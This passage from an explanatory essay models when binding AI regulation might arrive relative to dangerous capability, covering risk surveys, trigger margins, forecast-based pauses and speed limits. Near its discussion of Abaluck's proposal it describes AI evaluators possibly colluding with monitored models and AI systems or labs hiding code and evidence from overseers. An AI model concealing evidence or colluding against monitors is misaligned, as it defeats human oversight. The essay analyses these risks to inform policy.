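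A restriction on one release is much weaker than binding caution, though, and even this modest trigger is hard to define precisely. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models, but forecasters could disagree about whether it met the trigger.

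### Moving the levels together and apart

The next check is to move the trigger level and the danger level by the same amount in the same direction. In the earlier example, danger was at 10, the trigger was at 9, progress during the delay was half a unit and the spread was 0.5, which gave an estimate of 14 percent. If both levels go up by one unit, the gap left after the delay is still half a unit, so the estimate should still be 14 percent. If it changes, the forecaster needs to know what other than the gap is affecting the result.

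If the estimate changes when the trigger and the danger threshold move up by the same amount, there may be a good reason. When progress is accelerating, AI gains more capability during the same delay if the trigger is higher. Suppose progress starts at the earlier rate of 14 points a year and that rate doubles every year. During a six-month delay, AI gains about 8 points if it reaches the trigger today, but about 17 if the trigger is 20 points higher and AI reaches it in a year. Moving both levels up by 20 points therefore leaves about 8 points less between AI's capability at the end of the delay and the danger threshold. A worse reason is that the modeller tied the trigger to a fixed date or an old test score, so the trigger never moved.

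The next check is to move the danger level and the trigger in opposite directions. In the 14 percent example, lowering the danger level by a quarter of a unit and raising the trigger by the same amount closes the gap and raises the estimate to 32.5 percent. Reversing both moves lowers the estimate from 14 to 6 percent. Neither shift is extreme, because a quarter of a unit is less than the forecaster's standard deviation for either level (0.4 and 0.3).

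### What to publish beside the headline

A forecaster should publish the headline together with the chance of a late response and the risk in each case. A full statement might read:

> I put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 24 percent. I expect binding limits on training to take effect 5 index points before the danger level, give or take 12, so there is a 34 percent chance that they come too late. I put the risk at 60 percent if they come too late and 5 percent if they come in time. If my estimate of the gap is off by half a year of progress, the headline estimate could be anywhere from 14 to 36 percent.

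Readers can then disagree with one part of the estimate and keep the rest. Someone who accepts the 34 percent but thinks a late response carries only a 30 percent risk can calculate a headline estimate of about 13 percent. If they had only the 24 percent headline, they could only say that it seemed too high.

### Ten forecasters and one average

Surveys lose this information when they publish only an average. Suppose ten forecasters accept the risks of 5 and 60 percent, and each has a spread of 0.5. Five expect caution to come one unit before danger, and five expect it one unit after. The first five report about 6 percent and the others about 59. The average across all ten is 32.5 percent, the same as the estimate of one forecaster who expects a gap of zero and thinks either is equally likely to come first.

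Nobody in the group believes 32.5 percent. All ten are confident, and at least five are wrong about the gap. The most useful research would find out why they disagree, by asking each for a trigger level, a danger level and a delay. They might agree about AI and differ only on how quickly legislators act. In that case, further tests of AI's abilities would not settle the argument, but a study of how long comparable laws took could persuade half the group to switch sides. Each person who switched would change their estimate by more than 50 points.

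A forecaster working alone has no opponent to question and needs evidence on the least certain input, as long as that evidence could shift the estimated gap between the policy trigger and the danger threshold rather than only narrow its spread.

The average also hides how much a policy would matter. Suppose the single forecaster has a spread of 1.12, the same as the group's combined beliefs. If a government moves its trigger half a unit later, the single forecaster's estimate rises to 42 percent, but the group's average rises only to 37 percent.

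Reporting the median makes things worse, because an eleventh forecaster would move it to 6 or 59 percent, depending on which side that person takes.

Publishing the individual answers mostly solves the problem. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34. Answers were most often in the twenties, but a second cluster was at 50 percent and above, and nine people answered 70 percent or more. Nobody asked them whether they expected caution to come before danger, so it's unclear whether this separates the clusters.

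### Two early attempts to model the uncertainty

Bates, who has a background in health economics, tried two ways of adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's model. The first produced the 1.6 percent estimate mentioned earlier. In 2022 Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their probability of each step, assuming advanced AI is invented. Multiplying the group's typical answers gave an 18.7 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each drew one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied them. Many results were below 3 percent, but about one in twenty was 50 percent or more.

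The ordinary average of these results was 9.65 percent. Bates's headline of 1.6 percent was the *geometric mean of the odds*. To calculate it, you turn each probability into odds (20 percent is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiply all n odds together, take the nth root, and turn the answer back into a probability. This gives very small probabilities far more influence than the ordinary average does. For the ten forecasters above, it gives 24 percent instead of 32.5.

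Readers objected that the geometric mean was the wrong average for deciding what to do. One pointed out that Bates gave a 7.6 percent chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points, so the total risk can't be 1.6 percent. If the simulated results represent worlds we might be living in, that objection is decisive. Bates replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, and that the whole distribution mattered more than any average of it.

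They also objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives 10 percent for all six steps and another gives 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, most runs include several of the low answers, and the average falls below 3 percent. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the ordinary average was 17.3 percent, so the mixing had removed almost half of the estimated risk.

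A more fundamental objection concerned the model's structure. The model produces many low-risk results because it assumes that catastrophe happens only if every step in a chain goes wrong. If survival instead required several things to go right, the same procedure would produce many high-risk results. Bates agreed that the structure needed its own analysis.

In 2023 Bates published a model that is close to the two-level calculation but uses dates in place of capability levels. Bates gave each step in the chain a duration as well as a probability, because a chain of probabilities can't show whether catastrophe arrives before researchers solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In each of thousands of runs, the model recorded which came first: an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war.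 Bates held the step probabilities at their averages so that only the new structure could change the answer. The estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

The respondents' median date was between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. A forecast based only on these medians would always put catastrophe first, although about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first. Allowing for either order lowered the estimate, as it does whenever a forecaster starts by assuming that catastrophe comes first.

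The drop of a third overstates the improvement, because in some runs another disaster struck before an AI disaster could. Bates also treated alignment as a single event that removes all the danger and requires only time, when the real limit might be money or expertise. The model also leaves out government responses to AI, a weakness Bates acknowledged. It therefore shows that the assumed order of events can matter a good deal, but it doesn't estimate the chance that binding caution will come late.

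### How far published estimates differ

Published estimates differ in the outcome, the deadline and the people asked, often all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate exercise of this kind. In it, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a personal estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and forecasts from AIRO, a project in which AI systems predict AI disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts run by MIT researchers.

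| Forecasters | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
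| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| MIT panel, 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

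The MIT panel's figures are for $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction, so they look more alarming beside the others than they should. Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Axios lists Elon Musk's at about 20 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Differences in definition can't explain all the disagreement between estimates. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions, and the experts' median was still nearly six times the superforecasters' for mass death and eight times for extinction.

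Different assumptions about the gap could explain part of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving policy and society less time to adapt. In the two-level calculation, faster progress uses up more of the gap during the delay. Some also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which assumes that the trigger comes before the danger threshold.

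But nobody has shown how much of the disagreement comes from the gap. None of the figures in the table comes with an estimate of how likely a late response is, and rapidly improving AI might be more dangerous even if governments kept pace with it. If the risk is 5 percent with a timely response and 60 percent with a late one, changing the gap can only move the estimate between those two numbers. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent must therefore involve different views of the risks themselves.

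Recruitment and question wording probably affect the estimates too. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Rephrasing the question moved the general public's median estimate of extinction risk from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

### Whether such numbers belong in policy

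Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these probabilities. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restrictions to them, so it needs forecasts that somebody can explain. Insurers can count past car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Without such data or theory, the probabilities rest on the forecaster's judgment.

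A forecaster's good track record is little help in checking an estimate, because it reveals almost nothing about skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. It would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which is better using the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors. A forecaster could therefore overestimate tiny risks by a factor of a thousand without their track record showing it.

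The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader who pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented event. They ask for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. The reply weakens their case against restrictions, but it doesn't make the probabilities any more reliable.

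Splitting the headline estimate into parts makes its reliability a little easier to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, because people can check them within a few years. Such milestones include the first government restriction and AI reaching a given index score. But nobody can check a forecast of the risk after a late response in the same way, so an excellent record of forecasting triggers is no reason to trust a forecaster's 60 percent figure for that risk.

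Another reader asked what such a probability assumes about how people will respond. If we were certain to deflect every asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. Similarly, an AI estimate of 6 percent may be low only because the forecaster expects a law to take effect in time, and a legislator who sees only that figure could vote against the law. Publishing the risk after a late response makes this mistake less likely. The reader also doubted that anyone can define an AI risk "without mitigation", since companies make their models controllable partly to sell them. A forecaster should therefore say how much ordinary safety work the 60 percent already includes.

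Harford doubts that a correct number would be enough. A large maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been accurate and still misled the company. An average of 32.5 percent is of similarly little use to a government that needs to know whether its laws are too slow.

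*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) separates risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where the odds are unknown or don't exist. It examines Cappelen and colleagues' four ways to survive, which give a 6.25 percent chance of destruction if each has an even chance of working. But some methods of overseeing AI depend on other, aligned AI, and these are useless once alignment has failed. If half of the methods are like that, the chance rises to 9.4 percent. If a third depend on aligned AI and another third on a ban, it is 10.4 percent.

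There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If we give them an even chance as a group, the 6.25 percent estimate halves to about 3.1. If the group turns out to contain four separate ways, each with an even chance, the estimate falls to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that no particular number or range has a sensible basis, and that any estimate has to be conditional on what we assume about the unknown ways.

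Most of that swing comes from assigning a fresh 50 percent every time the list changes. A forecaster who sees a 50 percent chance that at least one of the unknown ways works, and then divides them into four equal parts, should give each part about a 16 percent chance of working. The total then stays at 3.1 percent unless there is evidence about the four. Grossi admits that treating unknown options as equally likely is controversial. Dividing the group consistently also doesn't justify the original 50 percent, so a forecaster should say that the headline covers only the routes on the list.

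Grossi also describes how a trigger could backfire. A warning shot leads to a ban, funding for AI research dries up, and the ban then fails. Powerful AI arrives when people know less about controlling it than they otherwise would have. A forecaster who takes this seriously needs a third case, in which caution comes in time but later collapses. If caution has a 70 percent chance of coming in time, but one in five timely attempts later collapses and leaves a 70 percent risk of catastrophe, the headline estimate is about 31 percent, compared with 21.5 percent if no attempt collapses.

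### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Treating the order as certain | The estimate stays flat as one level moves, then jumps |
| Confusing doubt about each level with doubt about the gap | The forecaster gives a range for both levels but can't say whether they would move together |
| Choosing the spread to get a moderate answer | The forecaster widened the spread after seeing the headline, with no new evidence |
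| Ignoring progress during the delay | Doubling the speed of AI progress leaves the estimate unchanged |
| Redefining danger but keeping the old risks | The danger level moves a long way and the 60 percent doesn't change |
| Keeping triggers that AI has already passed | Part of the trigger's range lies below today's best model, though nobody has acted |
| Averaging a divided panel | Hardly any individual answer is near the average |
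| Using a low estimate against the caution behind it | Somebody cites the headline as a reason to drop a law that the forecaster was counting on |
| Counting one response twice | The same law explains both a low chance of being late and a low risk after a late response |

Double counting is probably the hardest of these to notice, because each use of the law sounds reasonable. Suppose a forecaster expects a strict law and so puts the chance of a late response at 20 percent. The forecaster then lowers the risk after a late response from 60 to 30 percent, because the law would limit the damage. The headline estimate is then 10 percent. If the 60 percent already accounted for a law that arrives late, the headline estimate should have been 16 percent.

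## Choosing a trigger under uncertainty

Forecasters take the trigger level as given, but a regulator has to choose it. A regulator would set it as low as possible if precautions were free, but they are expensive and many AI models don't need them. Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment paper ties safeguards to a tripwire partly so that companies can avoid expensive measures for models that don't pose the risk. The same reasoning favors setting the trigger closer to the danger level, because each increase in the safety margin has to prevent enough expected harm to justify its cost.

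### How much margin to buy

A regulator can't choose the danger level, so choosing a trigger level means choosing the gap between them, *m*. Let *b* be the loss from starting caution one unit earlier, as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. In the first example AI gained two units a year, so *b* = 0.01 would mean that giving up half a year of AI's benefits is a hundredth as bad as a catastrophe.

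With the earlier risks of 5 percent for a timely response and 60 percent for a late one, the total expected loss is

$$\text{loss}(m) = bm + 0.05 + 0.55\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

A wider margin raises the first term and lowers the last. The best margin is where one more unit would cost exactly as much as it saves:

$$b = \frac{0.55}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad m = s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{0.22}{bs}}$$

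| Cost per unit, *b* | Spread, *s* | Best margin | Chance of a late response | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4.4 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.25 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.86 | 33% | 23% |

At the best margin, a small shift in either level changes the headline estimate at exactly the rate *b*. This rate is 1 percentage point per unit when caution is a light burden (*b* = 0.01) and 10 points when it is a heavy one (*b* = 0.1). When caution is a heavy burden, the estimate is therefore sensitive even if the trigger is well chosen. With *b* = 0.1 and a spread of 1, learning that danger begins half a unit earlier than expected raises the estimate from 11 to 17 percent. With *b* = 0.01, the same discovery raises it from 5.4 to 6.3 percent.

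Placing the trigger too close to danger adds more to the total loss than placing it too early by the same amount. With *b* = 0.01 and a spread of 1, a one-unit error adds 2.4 points if the trigger is too close and 0.7 if it is too early.

The last two rows of the table show that greater uncertainty can call for a smaller margin, contrary to what people often say. When the spread is wide, each unit of margin prevents only a few of the possible late responses, and at *b* = 0.1 that benefit is too small to justify the added margin. The best margin grows with the spread only until the spread reaches about 0.13/*b*. Once the spread exceeds 0.22/*b*, the formula has no solution. The drawback of every unit of margin then outweighs its benefit, so the best trigger by this calculation is the latest one allowed. That limit is 2.2 units when *b* is 0.1 and 22 units when *b* is 0.01.

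The formula also finds only a local optimum, so the regulator has to check both ends of the range of possible triggers. With *b* = 0.1 and a spread of 1, the best margin gives a total loss of 23 percent. A trigger four units *after* the danger level gives a lower loss, 20 percent, but only because the straight-line cost assumes that two extra years of unrestricted AI bring benefits worth 40 percent of everything a catastrophe would destroy. A regulator who doesn't believe that should stop the straight line well before that point. The cost isn't straight for early triggers either, because a halt costs a company far more than ordinary safeguards do.

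The same formula can estimate the value of research that narrows the spread. At *b* = 0.01, cutting the spread from 2 to 1 lowers the total loss by 2.3 points, mostly because the regulator can wait longer, as the best margin shrinks by 1.9 units. At *b* = 0.1, the same research lowers the loss by 8.6 points by reducing the risk. The chance of a late response falls from 33 to 10 percent, although the regulator now chooses a slightly larger margin. Better evidence about the two levels is therefore most valuable to people who think caution has large downsides, and they could reasonably be the most willing to fund it.

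### Triggering on a forecast of harm

A trigger set at a fixed test score doesn't move if danger turns out to begin at a lower score. The economist Abaluck (2026) proposes a trigger based on the forecast probability of harm instead, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned. If the probability were high enough, the regulator would step in, most naturally by imposing a pause. The lab could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

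Each forecast has to be as precise as a betting contract. Abaluck's example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, if OpenAI gives developers general access to a future GPT-7 a year before that date without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. This condition keeps forecasters from giving a low probability merely because they expect regulators to step in.

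If the forecasts are good, the trigger moves with the danger level. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.8 cut the spread from 1.41 to 0.63. At *b* = 0.01, the smaller spread lowers the best margin from 3.3 units to 1.7. At two units a year, the regulator can wait about ten months longer and will still be late less often.

Whether AI can forecast that well is disputed. Abaluck found that the best models of 2025–26 forecast about as well as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own ongoing test. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects that the test's human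 forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts.

Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the test in August and found none that had clearly beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. A model studying a secret training run will have no market price to copy.

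In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting platform Metaculus hid the professional forecasters' predictions from the bots so that the bots couldn't copy them. The team of professionals had clearly beaten the team of bots in the previous tournament. This time it won on the 99 shared questions by a margin small enough that luck could explain it, though nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

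Matching the best human forecasters may not be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that people answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, and a trigger based on forecasts with that bias would fire late.

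None of these tests gave the models inside information, which is the main advantage Abaluck expects them to have. Abaluck wants the evaluators to first show that they can accurately predict outcomes that come up often, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models, and how much one model can speed up the training of another. That would be a useful check, but it wouldn't show whether they can distinguish a 1 percent chance of extinction from a 5 percent chance.

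Abaluck also leaves the proposal's exact probability threshold to separate analysis, but says a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would clearly require immediate action. The right threshold depends on how much risk a pause removes. Suppose a year's pause does 2 percent as much harm as a catastrophe would. If it permanently removes half of the risk, it is worthwhile at a forecast of 4 percent. If it removes only a tenth, the forecast has to reach 20 percent. A yearly limit also lets risk accumulate, as a monthly hazard ceiling does. A lab that stayed just under 10 percent a year for five years would run a total risk of about 41 percent.

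Combining several risks into one headline number is also awkward. Abaluck suggests that the number could be the largest of the risks. Five independent risks of 4 percent would then be reported as 4 percent, although the chance of at least one disaster is 18 percent.

A lab that expects a high forecast to shut it down has a reason to hide evidence, and an AI system working inside the lab might too. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of the right to train models and criminal liability, and would have auditors check that the records are complete. Because the evaluators are built on frontier models and might collude with the models they watch, Abaluck would use models from different developers and not tell the labs which ones. Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding code. Concealment is probably the proposal's most serious weakness,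 because a forecast based on doctored records will be low when the danger is high, and the correlation that justified the smaller margin disappears.

Even a perfect 12-month forecast comes too late for a regulator who needs 18 months to act, so the regulator must already have the power to pause when the forecast risk rises.

### Limiting speed instead of level

Another approach is to regulate how fast AI advances, so that the exact placement of any one trigger matters less. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides, period by period, how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. People learn about it both by scaling it up and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it escapes part of the harm or captures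 an outsized share of the gains.

Suppose an expansion has an 80 percent chance of bringing society a benefit of 10 a year and a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 25 a year, and that a year from now everyone will know which is true. Expanding now and continuing for both years has an expected value of 2 × (8 − 5) = 6. Waiting a year and expanding only if it's safe has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so waiting is better for society. But a firm that bears only half of the harm values immediate expansion at 2 × (8 − 2.5) = 11, so it won't wait unless it is required to.

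Koh and Sanguanmoo's *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the technology's level in each period. The firm can move freely below the cap. The cap rises over time at a rate that depends on what the regulator has learned, following the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself.

They prove in their first theorem that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society a better result than the cap in the worst case, considering everything the firm might know and however much it might like risk. One possible case is that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than steering the technology itself. The harder part of the proof is showing that the other cases are no worse. If a firm that likes risk more than society does still chooses to go slower than the cap, its reasons for holding back are also good enough for society.

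The second theorem is about whether a regulator will keep to the rule it announces. The regulator may later find that a different rule would serve society better, and a firm that expects this can exploit it. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that keeps the worst-case guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. That is attractive after the collapse of Anthropic's pledge to halt. But the theorem assumes a regulator who cares only about society's welfare, and lobbying or an election could still overturn the rule.

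The case for the cap depends on two assumptions, that expansion is irreversible and that people learn by waiting. If society could reverse the expansion in the example after a year, expanding now would be worth 3 + 8 = 11, and the cap would be a mistake. If nobody learned anything during the year of waiting, waiting would be worth only 3, and expanding now would be worth 6. Irreversibility seems a fair assumption for AI, since nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. How much people learn by waiting is less certain, and it has changed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, whereas today's are excellent for studying it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looks premature in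 hindsight.

The model has one firm, with no rivals that might overtake it, and the cap takes effect at once. The paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

In the two-level calculation, a speed limit lowers risk by reducing how much capability AI gains during the response delay. The earlier law, with a trigger at 10, danger at 40, a spread of 12 and an 18-month delay, has a 23 percent chance of being late if AI gains 14 points a year, and the headline estimate is 17 percent. If a speed limit is already holding progress to 7 points a year, the chance of being late falls to 5 percent and the estimate to 8 percent, without anyone having to locate either level more precisely. However, AI then takes almost six years to reach level 40 instead of three, even if danger turns out to begin much higher.

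Some practical versions limit the inputs to AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the computing power used for capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That rule slows AI most if AI would otherwise improve itself very quickly. People who doubt that this will happen should expect the rule to hold companies back very little, so they might agree to it even if they disagree with others about the danger level.

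Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects slowing down as a substitute for stopping, arguing that a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog won't be saved by slowing from 90 km/h to 50. The objection is right if the driver doesn't use the extra time, because slowing down doesn't move the edge. It is weaker if the driver can learn where the edge is on the way, or if the lower speed makes it possible to brake in time.

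### What acting early costs

The first argument for waiting is that regulating too early could lose some of AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule compared with those of too little. They disagree about the value of *b* in the formula, which nobody has measured.

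Policy can change *b*, though. The think tank IFP proposes that when AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should move staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. People would keep many of the benefits of existing AI while frontier development slowed. Less benefit would be lost for each unit of margin, which justifies an earlier trigger.

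A pause might also last much longer than planned. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace doubts that society would forget about something so valuable. This is a better reason to think a pause would eventually end than to think it would end close to schedule.

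If a permanent stop is as bad as a catastrophe, then with *b* = 0.01 and a spread of 1, the best trigger leaves a total loss of 8 percent, compared with 60 percent without caution. The trigger is worthwhile unless the chance of a permanent stop exceeds about one half. But if the risk without caution is only 10 percent, a 3 percent chance of a permanent stop is enough to make the trigger not worthwhile. People who fear a permanent stop and people who fear a takeover may therefore disagree mostly about the risk after a late response.

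If precautions begin well before AI becomes dangerous, legislators will see months or years in which nothing terrible happens, and some will conclude that the warning was wrong. Suppose AI keeps improving under the precautions, and each unit of margin adds a 5 percent chance that legislators repeal them before AI reaches the danger level. Repeal raises the risk of catastrophe by 55 percentage points, so the chance of repeal adds about 0.028 to the expected loss for each unit of margin, nearly three times the 0.01 that each unit adds directly. This reduces the best margin at a spread of 1 from 2.5 units to about 1.9.

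A partial answer is to explain in advance what a warning means. If a trigger fires at a forecast of 10 percent and the forecast is accurate, disaster would follow only one time in ten, even without precautions. Abaluck's rule for ending a pause may also help, because a regulator who loosens precautions when the forecast falls gives legislators less reason to scrap them altogether.

Finally, rivals may catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position. A lead over rivals limits how long developers can wait. Stopping earlier doesn't extend that time, and it means using it to study weaker models, which may teach researchers less. The harm from waiting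 also jumps once the lead runs out, which is another reason not to trust a straight-line *b*.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has enough of an advantage and other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees. By contrast, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic delay can't be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

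### Knowing when "stop before" begins to bind

Many people who oppose a pause today would support stopping later, before AI can improve itself without human control. People with very different views of the danger can all make that promise because it requires nothing of them until the time comes to stop. In the 2026 debate about pacing AI, some people planning for an emergency deal between the United States and China asked how anyone would know that the time had come.

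AI self-improvement has no obvious starting point. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum from AI writing code to filter data, which companies have done for years, to AI building its successor with no human involved. Each step may look like a small extension of the last.

Measurement error makes this harder. Suppose a rule requires companies to stop before level 40, tests place a model's true level to within 5 points (one standard deviation), and auditors take three months to reach a decision. If AI gains 14 points a year, it gains 3.5 during the review. To be 95 percent sure of stopping in time, auditors have to start when a model measures about 28, ten months of progress short of the limit. If progress is twice as fast, they have to start at 25. The company can then truthfully argue that its best estimate is far below 40.

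Requiring proof of safety shifts the dispute to what counts as proof. A company would have to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape control, and halt if it can't. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous work. Westover adds that waiting until danger is near is a bad plan even if you know where the threshold is, because the measures for stopping may work less well than expected. The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's essay, had earlier said that its best guess at the ideal regime was a well-run limit on assessed risk, but warned that this would need more preparation.

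Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days avoids part of the problem because it starts on a date that auditors can check. It applies to every significantly stronger model, so nobody has to decide when self-improvement has begun. But "significantly stronger" still has to be defined, and a company could release many small improvements that each fall short. Even if the rule covered every small improvement, Lifland's modelling suggests it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

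A regulator could also make a halt the default when the evidence is unclear. The halt would take effect if a company couldn't show by a set date that its newest model was below the limit. Anthropic used a similar "cannot rule out" rule for its biological safeguards, but a company has much more to lose from admitting doubt when the result is a halt. An outside body would therefore have to set the date and judge the evidence. Such a rule would give a company that wants to continue a reason to pay for better tests.
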